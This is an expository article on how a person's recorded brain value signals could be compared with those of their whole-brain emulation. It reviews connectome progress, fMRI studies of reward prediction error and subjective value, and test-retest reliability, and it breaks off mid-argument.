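# Comparing a person's brain signals of value with those of their emulation

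## What a brain emulation is and how its value signals would be checked

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the outputs of one particular brain by running the same internal causal processes, at a stated level of detail. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the modern version of the idea in a 2008 roadmap. Neuroscientists want emulations for basic research and for testing treatments. Some people also hope that an emulation could let a person survive the death of their body, which is popularly called "uploading". For that purpose, it matters a great deal whether the emulated person would still want what the original wanted.

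A motive here means what a person is disposed to seek or avoid, and how strongly. Neuroscientists can partly measure motives in living people. They infer the subjective value of an option (how much it is worth to that person) from choices, ratings or bids, then look for brain activity that rises and falls with it. They often find such activity in the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobe. If researchers recorded these signals in a living person and later computed the same signals from that person's emulation, they could compare the two as a check on whether the motives had survived. Nobody has done this, because no human emulation exists. Any claim about how the comparison would turn out is therefore inferred from work on living people, animals and partial models.

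### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows Sandberg and Bostrom in distinguishing "simulation" from "emulation", which many writers use interchangeably. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target when given the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. An emulation does this by implementing the target's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail, so it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

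Their example is a large language model trained on a person's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but it would still be a simulation, because a diary holds far less information than is needed to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent a plausible answer, whereas a true emulation would access the memory trace itself or report that there was none. Similarly, a diary records some of its author's preferences but not the brain mechanisms that would produce new ones.

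A model counts as an emulation only if it meets minimum standards on several scales, including the accuracy of its wiring, its range of cell types and its treatment of neuromodulation. Neuromodulation is the slower chemical signalling by which substances such as dopamine change how whole circuits respond. A model can meet these standards and still be inaccurate. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, measured against a biological reference, and checking value signals would be one such measurement.

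### Why the recordings have to come first

The scan used to build an emulation would destroy the brain. Technicians chemically fix the dead tissue, remove the brain, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image each section, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

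After that, the person's living brain can no longer be scanned. If the emulation later behaves oddly around money, food, or its children, and nobody recorded the person's responses to those things, there will be nothing to compare its responses with. Someone has to decide in advance which motives to record and with which instruments.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe two uses for recordings made during life. The recordings would help set the model's parameters, because wiring alone does not determine how strongly or how fast neurons respond, and would then serve as benchmarks that the finished model must match. But if a recording helped to build the model, a match to it is weak evidence that the model is right.

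### How far the field has come

Complete connectomes exist only for small animals, with about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans* and several for the adult fruit fly. Several teams have imaged the whole brain of the larval zebrafish, but in late 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues described the proofreading as unfinished. The largest dense reconstruction in the mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human reconstruction is also about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain, and comes from temporal cortex that surgeons removed during an epilepsy operation. In the original release, experts had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells, spending more than three and a half hours on each. Storing images of a whole human brain at the resolution needed for this work would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

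A working model also needs more than a wiring diagram. Electron microscopy reveals little about which transmitters and receptors a synapse uses, and models still mostly leave out neuromodulation. This omission may be the most serious gap for value signals, because so much of the neuroscience of reward concerns dopamine. Even with perfect wiring, an emulation without a dopamine system would be a poor guide to a person's motives.

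Most news about brain emulation in 2026 has been about flies. In March, a San Francisco company released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks to food, stops to groom itself and eats. Co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called this the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", as quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*.

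Eon Systems' own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The brain model has about 140,000 very simple neurons, each of which sums its inputs and fires at a threshold, and roughly 50 million connections taken from a real fly's connectome. Events in the virtual world activate identified sensory neurons, and activity spreads through the network. A handful of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body, of which a real fly has over a thousand, then steer the virtual fly. Its movement changes what it senses next, and the loop repeats every 15 milliseconds. The engineers chose by hand how strongly the selected command neurons act on the body, and controllers they had trained to imitate real flies produce the walking.

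Eon Systems also acknowledges that the model largely lacks internal state, learning and hormonal change. In a living fly, hunger and satiety change the response to the same drop of sugar. If sugar triggers feeding in a model whether or not the animal has just eaten, the model has a reflex but little that could be called a motive.

Outside researchers were unconvinced. *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, in The Transmitter, reports that Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team posted a deliberately absurd counterexample two weeks after the announcement. They connected a model of the roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained an artificial network to translate worm motor signals into fly leg movements, and the fly walked. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said that a random network connected in this way might do as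 well, and that Eon had not published enough for anyone to tell. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly". The Transmitter describes Eon's training method as reinforcement learning, while Eon describes it as imitation learning. The objection applies to both methods, because a trained controller can produce the behaviour that viewers credit to the brain.

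A second wave of demonstrations came in September, after the release of a male fly connectome that includes the nerve cord. Hobbyists had virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) reviewed the projects whose source code he could find and concluded that most do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. "We have not uploaded flies," he wrote. He pointed out that the connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the cells.

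So the outlook for human emulation has not changed much. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, one of whose investigators co-wrote the 2025 report, put full fly and zebrafish emulations three to eight years away and a human one "likely a few decades away". Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) states that there is no validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. The foundation has a reason to stress this gap, because it is building a benchmark to fill it, but nothing in the fly episode contradicts the claim.

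### Two levels of test, and what an internal check could add

The fullest proposal for validation is *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025), by Linssen and Koene, two researchers at the same foundation. They define fidelity as the degree of correspondence between the real person and the emulation, and suggest measuring it at two levels.

At the lower level, tests check the dynamics of the network by comparing measures such as overall firing rates, the spread of intervals between spikes, correlations between neurons, and responses to stimuli. These tests can catch purely technical faults. For example, if the program advances time in steps that are too large, neurons fire in a false synchrony that fades as the steps get smaller.

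The upper level covers cognition and behaviour, tested with mazes, memory tasks, language tasks, planning puzzles and questions about personal memories. The aim is for the emulation to match the person's profile, not to score highly, so the emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic too. The example tasks mostly test skills, and none measures how much one option is worth to someone compared with another.

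Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive battery of tests as "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging fidelity, because nobody knows which tests are indispensable, which overlap or what score is good enough, and because researchers cannot yet generally interpret spiking data. They add that becoming an emulation is such an upheaval that it might by itself change a person's needs, desires and goals. They see this as a reason to give the first battery directly after the upload, before experience in the new state has had time to change the person.

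Value signals would fall between the two levels. They are internal, like the network measures, but interpreting them requires a task in which the person wants something. They are worth checking because an emulation could give the right answers for different internal reasons. Suppose a man always turns down a second glass of wine because it hardly appeals to him. His emulation also turns it down, but only by restraining a strong craving. The two would be indistinguishable on a questionnaire and at most dinners, but the emulation might accept the wine under stress or fatigue, when its restraint weakens. A recording that measured how much each wanted the wine, separately from the decision, could in principle show the difference before then.

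A perfect emulation would run the same processes as the original brain, so its value signals could not diverge from the person's. But the builders could not know that their emulation was perfect, because they would have inferred many of its parameters, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that passive recordings are often too weak to determine those parameters uniquely.

The same problem limits the internal check. Zanichelli and colleagues review human-scale models, including one by Lu and colleagues with 86 billion simplified neurons, whose connections come from coarse brain imaging, not a map of synapses. Lu and colleagues adjusted the model until its simulated scanner signal resembled real scans from a visual rating task, reaching a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. The model is not an emulation of a person, so a model can evidently match a brain scan fairly well even if its mechanisms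 are wrong, at least when it has been fitted to the scan.

### Three ways to record

Functional MRI is the only one of the three main methods that needs no surgery. Active neurons draw in oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects this change, known as the BOLD signal. Functional MRI covers the whole brain, but its signal lags neural activity by seconds and averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues judge it too coarse for building an emulation. Checking an emulation, however, requires only a signal that tracks value and that researchers can also compute from the model.

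Intracranial EEG uses electrodes placed in or on the brain, usually to help doctors find the source of a patient's epileptic seizures. The electrodes record the summed currents of many nearby neurons, millisecond by millisecond, but only at the sites the patient's treatment requires. Finer probes can distinguish individual neurons. In one set of operations, surgical teams recorded up to about 100 neurons at once, typically for 10 to 20 minutes.

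Voltammetry measures the concentration of molecules such as dopamine in the brain. Researchers vary the voltage on a thin electrode, and these molecules gain or lose electrons at characteristic voltages. A statistical model estimates the concentration from the resulting current many times a second. The estimate applies only to the tissue around the electrode tip, and in people, researchers use the method only in patients who are having brain surgery for other reasons.

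### The comparison in five steps

1. **Record the person on a task.** A volunteer chooses between snacks, gambles or payments while the instruments run. This fails if the task never engages the motive in question, if the electrodes sit in the wrong place, or if the person's signal varies so much from day to day that it cannot serve as a reference.

2. **Scan the brain and build the emulation.** Tracing errors, missing molecular detail and wrongly inferred parameters can all enter here. So can time, since a person's tastes may change between the last recording and the scan.

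3. **Run the emulation on the same task.** It needs some equivalent of eyes and hands, and for many rewards it needs a body as well. A sandwich is worth little to someone with no stomach. An accurate emulation in the wrong circumstances would produce the wrong value signal.

4. **Convert its activity into a synthetic recording.** An emulation yields spikes and voltages, while a scanner yields a blood signal. A forward model, a set of equations for what a given instrument would have recorded, has to bridge the two. Linssen and Koene mention local blood flow among the processes that designers might reasonably leave out, in which case the forward model would have to put it back. Any error in those equations could pass for a change in motives.

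5. **Compare the two recordings and draw a conclusion.** Most people's reward regions respond to winning money, so a rough match could come from almost any working human brain. The emulation should resemble its own original more closely than it resembles strangers, and about as closely as the original resembled himself or herself on another day.

A mismatch at the last step does not show which earlier step went wrong. Errors can also cancel. If the engineers adjust the forward model until the synthetic recording agrees with the real one, they may hide a fault in the emulation. Before using the forward model to judge an emulation, researchers therefore need to test it on living brains in which they can record the neurons and the scanner signal at the same time.

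## Group brain-imaging studies of reward and value

Most of what neuroscientists know about value signals in people comes from functional MRI studies of groups. In a typical study, about twenty volunteers each lie in a scanner while they win money, taste juice or choose between snacks, and the researchers look for brain areas where the BOLD signal tracks value in the group as a whole. Anyone comparing a person with an emulation would use this work to decide which brain areas to examine and which tasks to run. They would also need to know what besides value could produce the same activity.

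### Prediction errors and how researchers find them

Many of these experiments involve learning. The volunteer tries different options, sees what each one pays, and gradually comes to expect more from some than from others. Researchers describe this with a simple rule:

error = R − V

new V = V + α × error

R is the reward the person receives on this trial, and V is the reward they expected from the option they chose. The difference, R − V, is the reward prediction error, which is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. The learning rate, α, sets how much this error changes the expectation, from not at all when α is 0 to replacing it with the latest reward when α is 1.

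Suppose a button pays either $10 or nothing. The person starts with no expectation of reward, and their α is 0.5:

| Trial | V before | R | Error | V after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | +10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | +5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 0 | −7.5 | 3.75 |

The second $10 is worth as much as the first, but it produces half the error because the person partly expected it.

Researchers cannot observe V or α, so they infer them from behaviour. They look for the α that makes the rule best predict the volunteer's choices, then run the rule through the whole session to get an error for every trial. On a timeline of the session, they place a brief pulse at each outcome, as tall as the error on that trial and pointing downwards if the error is negative. The blood response to neural activity takes about five seconds to peak and then dies away, so they replace each pulse with a curve of that shape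 and add up the curves where they overlap. This gives the BOLD signal they would expect from a region that codes prediction errors. They then fit an equation to the measured signal in each voxel, a small cube of brain usually a few millimetres wide:

BOLD(t) = b₀ + b₁ × predicted signal(t) + other terms + noise

The other terms account for things like head movement. The coefficient b₁ measures how strongly the voxel follows the prediction. The researchers average b₁ over all the volunteers and test whether the average differs from zero.

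Trutti (2024), in *Investigating structure and function of the dopaminergic midbrain*, applied a method of this kind to 37 people in an unusually powerful 7-tesla scanner. The volunteers chose between abstract symbols over 204 trials. In one pair, the better symbol earned 100 points 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time. In another pair, the odds were 70% and 30%. Partway through, the odds switched without warning, which kept the errors large. Activity tracked the errors in the striatum, the amygdala, the hippocampus and parts of the cortex, but not in the midbrain. The midbrain result was unexpected, because animal research indicates that dopamine neurons there signal these errors. Trutti suggests that the midbrain may be too hard to image, since the relevant structures are small, deep and close to pulsing blood vessels.

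Other studies that fit learning rules also tend to find prediction errors in the ventral striatum, and tend to find V itself in the vmPFC. The exact map depends partly on the analysis, including whether researchers estimate a separate α for each person or use one value for everybody. That choice would matter a great deal with an emulation. If researchers fitted a new α to the emulation's choices, b₁ could match the original's even if the emulation learned twice as fast, so they would also have to compare the learning rates.

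### Conditions that any prediction-error signal must meet

A region can correlate with prediction errors without coding them. The error includes the reward, R, so a region that only responds to reward will follow the error to some extent. Rutledge, Dean and colleagues (2010), in *Testing the Reward Prediction Error Hypothesis with an Axiomatic Model*, raise this problem and offer a test that does not depend on a particular learning model. Their approach comes from economics, where theorists often start from axioms, short conditions that the data must satisfy if a theory is true. Caplin and Dean, in *Axiomatic Neuroeconomics*, remark that the method dominates economic decision theory but that few neuroscientists have embraced it.

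The test uses lotteries with known odds, so nobody has to guess what the volunteer has learned. Imagine lotteries in which a person either wins or loses $5, and write δ(z, p) for the brain's response when they get prize z from lottery p. A signal that codes prediction errors must meet three conditions:

1. **The ranking of prizes stays the same.** If winning produces a larger response than losing in one lottery, it must do so in every lottery that offers both. In symbols, if δ(z, p) > δ(w, p), then δ(z, q) > δ(w, q).

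2. **The ranking of lotteries stays the same.** A win is a bigger surprise when the chance of winning was 25% than when it was 75%, so it should produce a larger response. A loss is less disappointing at 25% than at 75%, so the response to losing should also be higher at 25%. In symbols, if δ(z, p) > δ(z, q), then δ(w, p) > δ(w, q).

3. **Certain outcomes all produce the same response.** Someone who knew they would win $5 and someone who knew they would lose $5 have both had no surprise, so both errors are zero.

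The conditions do not depend on α or assume that $10 is twice as rewarding as $5. If a region's activity violates one of them, no choice of learning rate or reward scale can make that activity consistent with coding prediction errors.

Rutledge and colleagues found that activity in the striatum, medial prefrontal cortex, amygdala and posterior cingulate cortex (towards the back of the brain's midline) met the conditions. Activity in the anterior insula, a fold of cortex beneath the side of the brain, did not. They suggest this region may respond to an outcome's salience, meaning how much it stands out or matters, whether good or bad.

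*The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error* reports a similar pattern with pleasant and unpleasant liquids. The insula responded more strongly to a pleasant drink when the chance of getting it had been 50% than when the drink had been certain, which fits a reward prediction error. But it also responded more strongly to missing the drink after a 50% chance than after no chance at all. A reward prediction error signal should have fallen in that case, because the outcome was worse than expected. The paper interprets the response as an error about risk instead.

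If an emulation's striatum failed to meet these conditions on a task where living people's striata meet them, that would be good evidence of a fault in how the emulation handles reward. Passing would be much less informative, because the conditions concern only the order of responses. A miser and someone who barely cares about money could both pass.

### Where activity follows value

Researchers also study value without any learning, by putting the subjective value of each option in place of the errors in the equation above.

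*The valuation system* (Bartra, McGuire and Kable, 2013), the largest of the main reviews, combined 206 studies with 3,857 participants. It took the locations where each study reported its strongest effects and calculated, for every point in the brain, the percentage of studies with such a location within 10 millimetres. Among the 200 studies that found more activity for higher value, this percentage reached 42% in the left striatum and 23.5% in the vmPFC. The percentages measure how consistently studies found an effect in a place, not how large the effect was. The median study had only 17 participants, so many could easily have missed a real effect.

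Studies found value effects in the vmPFC more often when people were considering a decision (22 of 27 studies) than when the reward arrived (72 of 140). The striatum showed no clear difference between the two stages. A recording made for later comparison with an emulation should therefore include real decisions as well as rewards.

Bartra and colleagues included only healthy young adults, and they left out physical pain and psychoactive drugs because each has a large literature of its own. Avoiding pain and craving a drug are among the strongest motives people have, and the same map may not apply to them.

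Clithero and Rangel, in *Informatic parcellation of the network involved in the computation of subjective value*, reviewed 81 studies and set a stricter requirement, that activity vary by degrees with value rather than just differ between "high" and "low". They again found the vmPFC and ventral striatum, along with the posterior cingulate. The two reviews searched much of the same literature at about the same time, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

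Clithero and Rangel also combined the full statistical maps from 21 comparisons made in one laboratory, which is a more sensitive method than working from published locations. The evidence for value signals was strong in the vmPFC, but weaker in the ventral striatum than in the larger review. The same laboratory had found striatal value signals in several individual studies, and Clithero and Rangel could not explain why some tasks produce them and others do not. So if an emulation showed no striatal signal, nobody could tell whether this was a fault unless the original person had done exactly the same task.

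Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, warn that mixing tasks and types of reward may have distorted the earlier maps. They restrict their review to one kind of auction. The volunteer states the most they would pay for an item, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the bid, the volunteer buys the item at the drawn price. The volunteer's best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to them, because a higher bid risks overpaying and a lower one risks missing a bargain. The auction would suit a baseline recording well because it gives each item a value in money, not just a rank.

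### A common currency for unlike goods

People often choose between unlike things, such as a meal out and an evening with a friend. According to the common-currency hypothesis, the brain does this by coding their values on one scale. If so, a record of values on that scale would show how much of one thing a person would give up for another, which is an important part of their motives.

The evidence that different rewards involve the same brain regions is fairly strong. Bartra and colleagues compared 82 studies of money with 33 studies of rewards that people experience directly, such as drinks, smells, music and attractive faces. Both kinds of reward produced effects in the striatum and the vmPFC, although the effects of money were more consistent in parts of the striatum. Bartra and colleagues then looked for areas that met five requirements: mainly positive effects of value, effects during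 decisions, effects when rewards arrived, effects for money and effects for direct rewards. Only two clusters met all five, one in the ventral striatum and one in the vmPFC, each about four cubic centimetres.

Clithero and Rangel divided their studies into money, food and everything else, including pictures of faces and donations to charity. Only part of the vmPFC showed effects for all three. Within the vmPFC, food tended to produce effects further back and money further forward, which they interpreted as a gradient from concrete to abstract rewards. They caution that these comparisons had limited statistical power.

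Reviews like these compare different people in different laboratories. Evidence is more convincing when the same volunteers evaluate several kinds of goods. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics* describes such an experiment by Chib and colleagues, in which activity in one area of the vmPFC tracked how much people were willing to pay for money gambles, snacks and trinkets.

According to *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, the volunteers valued the three kinds of goods about equally, so the overlap does not come from one kind being much more attractive. *The Measurement of Subjective Value and Its Relation to Contingent Valuation* reports a comparable result with four categories of goods and four ways of measuring preference. Activity in the ventral striatum, vmPFC and posterior parietal cortex followed people's preferences, even when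 the researchers left out any one category.

Even so, an overlap does not prove that there is a single scale, because a voxel could contain neurons that respond to food mixed with others that respond to money. The voxel's average signal would rise in both cases.

Pattern analysis can partly overcome this problem. Instead of averaging over a region, researchers train a program to read value from the pattern of activity across many voxels. If a program trained on food can also read the value of other goods, the region has a code that does not depend on the category, but if the program works only for food, the code is specific to food. McNamee and colleagues used this approach in 2013 and found a general code in an upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex, and codes specific to food and to consumer goods in separate areas lower down.

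If that is right, a test that uses only money could miss a lot. An emulation that kept its original's attitude to money but lost interest in food might show entirely normal responses to winning and losing money. Researchers would need recordings for each kind of motive they wanted to check, and would need to keep the fine pattern of activity within each region as well as the regional average.

### Salience and attention

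Most experiments on value offer only good things. In these, the most valuable option is usually also the most exciting, so a region that responds to excitement, or salience, will appear to follow value. Including losses separates the two, because a value signal should be lowest for a large loss, while a salience signal should be high for both a large loss and a large gain.

Bartra and colleagues found this second, U-shaped pattern in the anterior insula and parts of the striatum, where activity rose with the size of both rewards and penalties. The effect in the striatum was especially clear while people were waiting to respond. In a common task, a cue shows how much money is at stake, and the volunteer must then press a button quickly to win it or to avoid losing it. Of 11 studies of such tasks that found more activity for worse prospects, nine found it in the same part of the right striatum.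 Perhaps the striatum was preparing the person to act, which is equally necessary for winning money and for avoiding a loss.

The vmPFC looks more like a region that follows value. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation* reports separate estimates of the effects of value and salience in 18 people. Activity in the vmPFC followed value but showed no significant effect of salience, while activity in the ventral striatum followed both. With so few volunteers, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of salience in the vmPFC, but the result agrees with the larger review.

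This distinction would matter when checking an emulation. Suppose a woman loves dogs but her emulation is terrified of them. A picture of a dog might produce a strong response in the ventral striatum of both. Researchers who compared only the size of that response could mistake the emulation's fear for the woman's love of dogs. They could guard against this by including things the woman dislikes in the test and by recording several brain regions.

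Attention is harder to rule out, because people look longer and think harder about things they want. In the vmPFC, the ease of a choice could also be mistaken for value. Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack (2017), in *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity*, analysed 466 experiments and found that value regions overlap considerably with the default mode network, a set of regions that are more active when people are not concentrating on an outside task. The overlap lies in the central vmPFC and the upper part of the posterior cingulate. Choosing between something delicious and something dull takes little concentration, so some of the extra activity for the delicious item could come from the ease of the choice. Varying difficulty and value independently would help to separate these explanations.

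### Whether the brain computes value at all

Hayden and Niv made a more radical objection in 2021. They doubt that the brain normally represents economic value, meaning a quantity on a common scale, or uses it to choose. Economists can describe any sufficiently consistent chooser as if they were maximising value, but this does not show how the brain makes the choices. A person could choose by a rule of thumb, such as taking whichever snack has less sugar. They could also learn directly what to do in each situation. If taking the apple has turned out well, the tendency to take it grows stronger, without the brain storing what an apple is worth.

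On this view, the correlation between brain activity and value is unsurprising, because value correlates with attention, arousal, how likely a person is to choose something and how hard they will work for it, and some part of the brain must process each of these.

The best reply to Hayden and Niv from imaging studies is that the same signal appears in many different circumstances. Activity in the vmPFC follows value during decisions and when rewards arrive, for food and for money, and whether researchers measure preference by choices or by bids. Attention or response preparation would have to explain all of these cases. People can also put a price on an item they have never chosen before, which is difficult to explain if they have only learned what to do in familiar situations. But Hayden and Niv need only claim that people do not compute value by default, and being asked for a price may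 cause the brain to produce one.

A stronger test would work in the opposite direction, from brain activity to preferences. *Neurally Revealed Preference and Beliefs over Resolving Uncertainty*, an undated project description from a Max Planck institute in Tübingen, outlines an attempt to infer people's preferences and beliefs from activity in the ventral striatum and compare them with those revealed by their behaviour. In a behavioural pilot with 55 people, valuations closely followed the odds of winning, as the theory predicts. Scanning was still in progress when the description was written, so it does not yet show whether the inferred preferences and beliefs match behaviour.

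Imaging alone probably cannot settle this dispute, because it shows which activity accompanies a choice, not which activity causes it. A comparison with an emulation does not depend entirely on the outcome, since a faithful emulation should produce the same activity whether or not that activity represents value. The outcome matters more for interpreting a match. If people mostly learn directly what to do, value signals may not capture much of what motivates them, and two people with similar signals could behave quite differently in a new situation.

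### Why a group average does not identify a person

All the main findings above are averages over people. Suppose the average b₁ in a group is 1. Every volunteer might have a b₁ close to 1, or half might have 0 and the other half 2. With enough volunteers, both groups would show a significant effect in the same region, but only in the second would the signal be much use for telling volunteers apart.

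The usual analysis treats these differences between people as noise. Researchers are most likely to find a significant effect when everyone responds alike, so the tasks they have come to rely on may be the ones that distinguish people least. They also warp each brain image to fit a standard template and often blur it, which makes a shared effect easier to find but removes some of the detail specific to each person.

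An emulation built from the wrong person's brain could therefore reproduce every group result described here and still have a stranger's tastes.

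## Repeated scans of the same person

To show that an emulation has its original's motives and not a stranger's, researchers need a signal that differs between people but stays fairly steady within each person. Finding one requires scanning the same people on the same task at least twice, days, months or even years apart. The results for reward have mostly been poor. In several studies, the strength of a person's striatal response to money in one session barely predicted its strength in the next.

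### How to measure the stability of a signal

The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

The variance between people comes from differences in their long-run averages, and the variance within people comes from changes between sessions. Suppose people's averages have a standard deviation of 1 unit, while each person's sessions have a standard deviation of 3 units around their own average. Squaring these gives variances of 1 and 9, so the ICC is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. Researchers commonly call an ICC below 0.40 poor and one above 0.75 excellent.

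The ICC also determines how well a single session could identify someone. If the total variance is 1, two sessions of the same person differ with a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − ICC)), and sessions of two different people differ with a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41:

| ICC | Same person, two sessions | Two different people | Chance of picking the right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.34 | 1.41 | 52% |
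| 0.35 | 1.14 | 1.41 | 57% |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 1.41 | 74% |

The last column assumes that you have one session from a woman, compare it with two more, one from her and one from a stranger, and pick the closer one as hers. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and with an ICC of 0.10 you would do hardly any better (assuming that the signal follows a bell curve). At that ICC, even a perfect emulation would resemble its original barely more than a stranger would, because the original barely resembles herself from one session to the next. Even with an ICC of 0.80 you would be wrong about a quarter of the time, so one number from one session is too unreliable to identify a person.

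A low ICC can mean that the measurement is noisy or that the person changed. To tell these apart, researchers check split-half reliability, which is how well two halves of the trials from a single session agree. If the halves disagree, the measurement is noisy. If they agree but the sessions do not, something changed between the sessions.

*Behavioural and Neural Reliability of a Pavlovian‐to‐Instrumental Transfer Task* (Belanger, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports both split-half and retest reliability. Volunteers learned to collect "good" shells and reject "bad" ones, then did this again while pictures associated with winning or losing money filled the background. Sixty-nine people had two brain scans about three weeks apart, and 91 young men had two scans three years apart. For brain activity on trials where the picture matched the correct action or conflicted with it, split-half reliability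 was 0.59 to 0.80, but retest ICCs were only 0.13 to 0.51.

They also looked for brain activity linked to the effect of the pictures' value on how vigorously people pressed the button. This part of the experiment is the closest to motivation, and every reliability figure for it was below 0.17. Belanger and colleagues suggest that this activity reflects a person's current state, which can change. But a state that lasted through the session should have made the two halves agree, and they did not, so noise seems the simpler explanation.

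### Retest studies of reward

Many retest studies use the monetary incentive delay task, in which a cue announces a sum of money and people press a button quickly to win it. The computer usually adjusts the time limit so that each person succeeds on about two-thirds of trials. Researchers then subtract the brain's response to a cue worth nothing from its response to a cue worth money. A reviewer for PCI RR, a service that evaluates study plans before researchers carry them out, found 410 publications in a quick search for the task.

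*Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response* (Mattoni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the earlier evidence. The broadest source is a 2020 meta-analysis by Elliott and colleagues, which combined 90 experiments on many kinds of fMRI task, with about 1,000 participants. The mean ICC was 0.397, and the ICCs for reward tasks ranged from 0.14 to 0.59.

Retest reliability depends partly on how researchers process the scans, so a low value might only reflect a poor choice of method. Demidenko, Mumford and Poldrack checked this in 2024 by running data from several large studies of the monetary incentive delay task through many analysis pipelines. In the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, the ICC was below 0.10. Some choices raised reliability a little, such as blurring the images more, or comparing the response to money with a resting baseline instead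 of with a cue that offered no money. But the baseline comparison also includes the effects of seeing a cue and preparing to press a button, and it may be more stable because of these effects, which have little to do with reward.

#### Learning between sessions

The task itself can change a person. Chase, Fournier and colleagues (2015), in *Accounting for Dynamic Fluctuations across Time when Examining fMRI Test-Retest Reliability*, scanned 37 healthy people twice, about a week apart, while they guessed whether hidden cards were higher or lower than five. An arrow showed whether they might win $1 or lose 50 cents, and half the time the win or loss then happened. In the right ventral striatum, the ICC was 0.01 for the prediction error at the outcome and 0.20 for the response to the arrow. In the same scans, the ICCs for visual cortex activity were 0.52 on the left and 0.36 on the right, so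 the scanners could evidently measure something repeatable.

Chase and colleagues argue that the striatal signal changed because people learned. When a cue reliably predicts a reward, learning theory implies that the error signal should move from the reward to the cue. In the first session, the striatum responded to prediction errors at the outcome but not to the arrow. A week later this had reversed. The more a person's response to the arrow grew, the more their response to the outcome tended to drop.

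This is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. The average rise in the response to the arrow was not statistically significant, and the pattern was less clear in the left striatum. The version of the ICC they used is not affected by changes that are the same for everyone, so learning could lower it only if some people changed more than others. Each session also had just 24 trials, six of each outcome, so noise could account for much of the result.

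If Chase and colleagues are right, researchers would have to choose carefully which of the original's sessions to compare with an emulation. A faithful emulation would remember the task, so if the original had done it ten times before the scan, the emulation would be doing it for the eleventh time. Its responses might be very different from those in the original's first attempt.

#### Where the striatum looks more stable

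Other studies have found more stability. In *Is the encoding of Reward Prediction Error reliable during development?*, Keren, Chen and colleagues (2018) tested children aged about ten and a half, then retested them after three months and after three years. The right insula's response to negative prediction errors was highly reliable over both intervals. The striatum's response to prediction errors was less consistent, and its reliability became significant only after the analysis accounted for factors that might have affected signal quality. However, the striatum's overall activity during feedback was highly reliable. So the overall strength of the striatum's response to feedback may be characteristic of the child, while the part of the response that tracks prediction errors is much harder to reproduce.

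*Test-retest reliability of dopaminergic fPET and fMRI measures during reward processing* (2026) also reports better results at feedback, with fMRI ICCs of 0.61 to 0.67 in the nucleus accumbens and, for losses, in the caudate, another part of the striatum. Most of its other fMRI values were between 0.40 and 0.46. Signals in the striatum are therefore not always unstable. But published values range from about zero to above 0.6, so researchers would need to test whether a given task produces a stable signal.

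### The Night Owls Scan Club

Most retest studies scan many people twice, which is a poor way to find out why one person's signal changes. Mattoni and colleagues instead scanned four people, aged 22 to 26, in a project they named the Night Owls Scan Club. The volunteers came in the evening about twice a week for up to 12 sessions each, and 44 sessions in total produced usable data.

In every session, participants did two runs of two tasks. One was a version of the monetary incentive delay task in which they could win $3 or nothing. The other was a card-guessing game in which they and a partner both won $5 for a correct guess and both lost $2.50 for a wrong one. Between the runs, they thought about a happy memory while soothing music played, to improve their mood. They also rated their mood six times and their sleepiness twice.

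Mattoni and colleagues measured the reward response as the average activity in the ventral striatum. They also measured it as the similarity between the person's whole map of activity and a "reward signature", a pattern across the brain that an earlier team had validated as a marker of reward.

The two halves of a run agreed fairly well, but sessions only a few days apart did not. For the anticipation of money, split-half reliability was 0.61 in the ventral striatum and 0.58 for the signature, while retest ICCs were between 0.07 and 0.15. In the card game, split-half reliability was 0.48 and 0.45, respectively, and retest ICCs ranged from almost zero to 0.36.

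As a rough illustration, if the ICC were 0.10 and the split-half reliability 0.60, about 10% of the variance would come from lasting differences between people, 40% from noise, and 50% from something that stayed the same during a run but differed between sessions. Mattoni and colleagues conclude that the reward response mostly reflects a person's passing state, not a stable trait.

I would accept this only in part, one might say, because each half of the comparison has a weakness.

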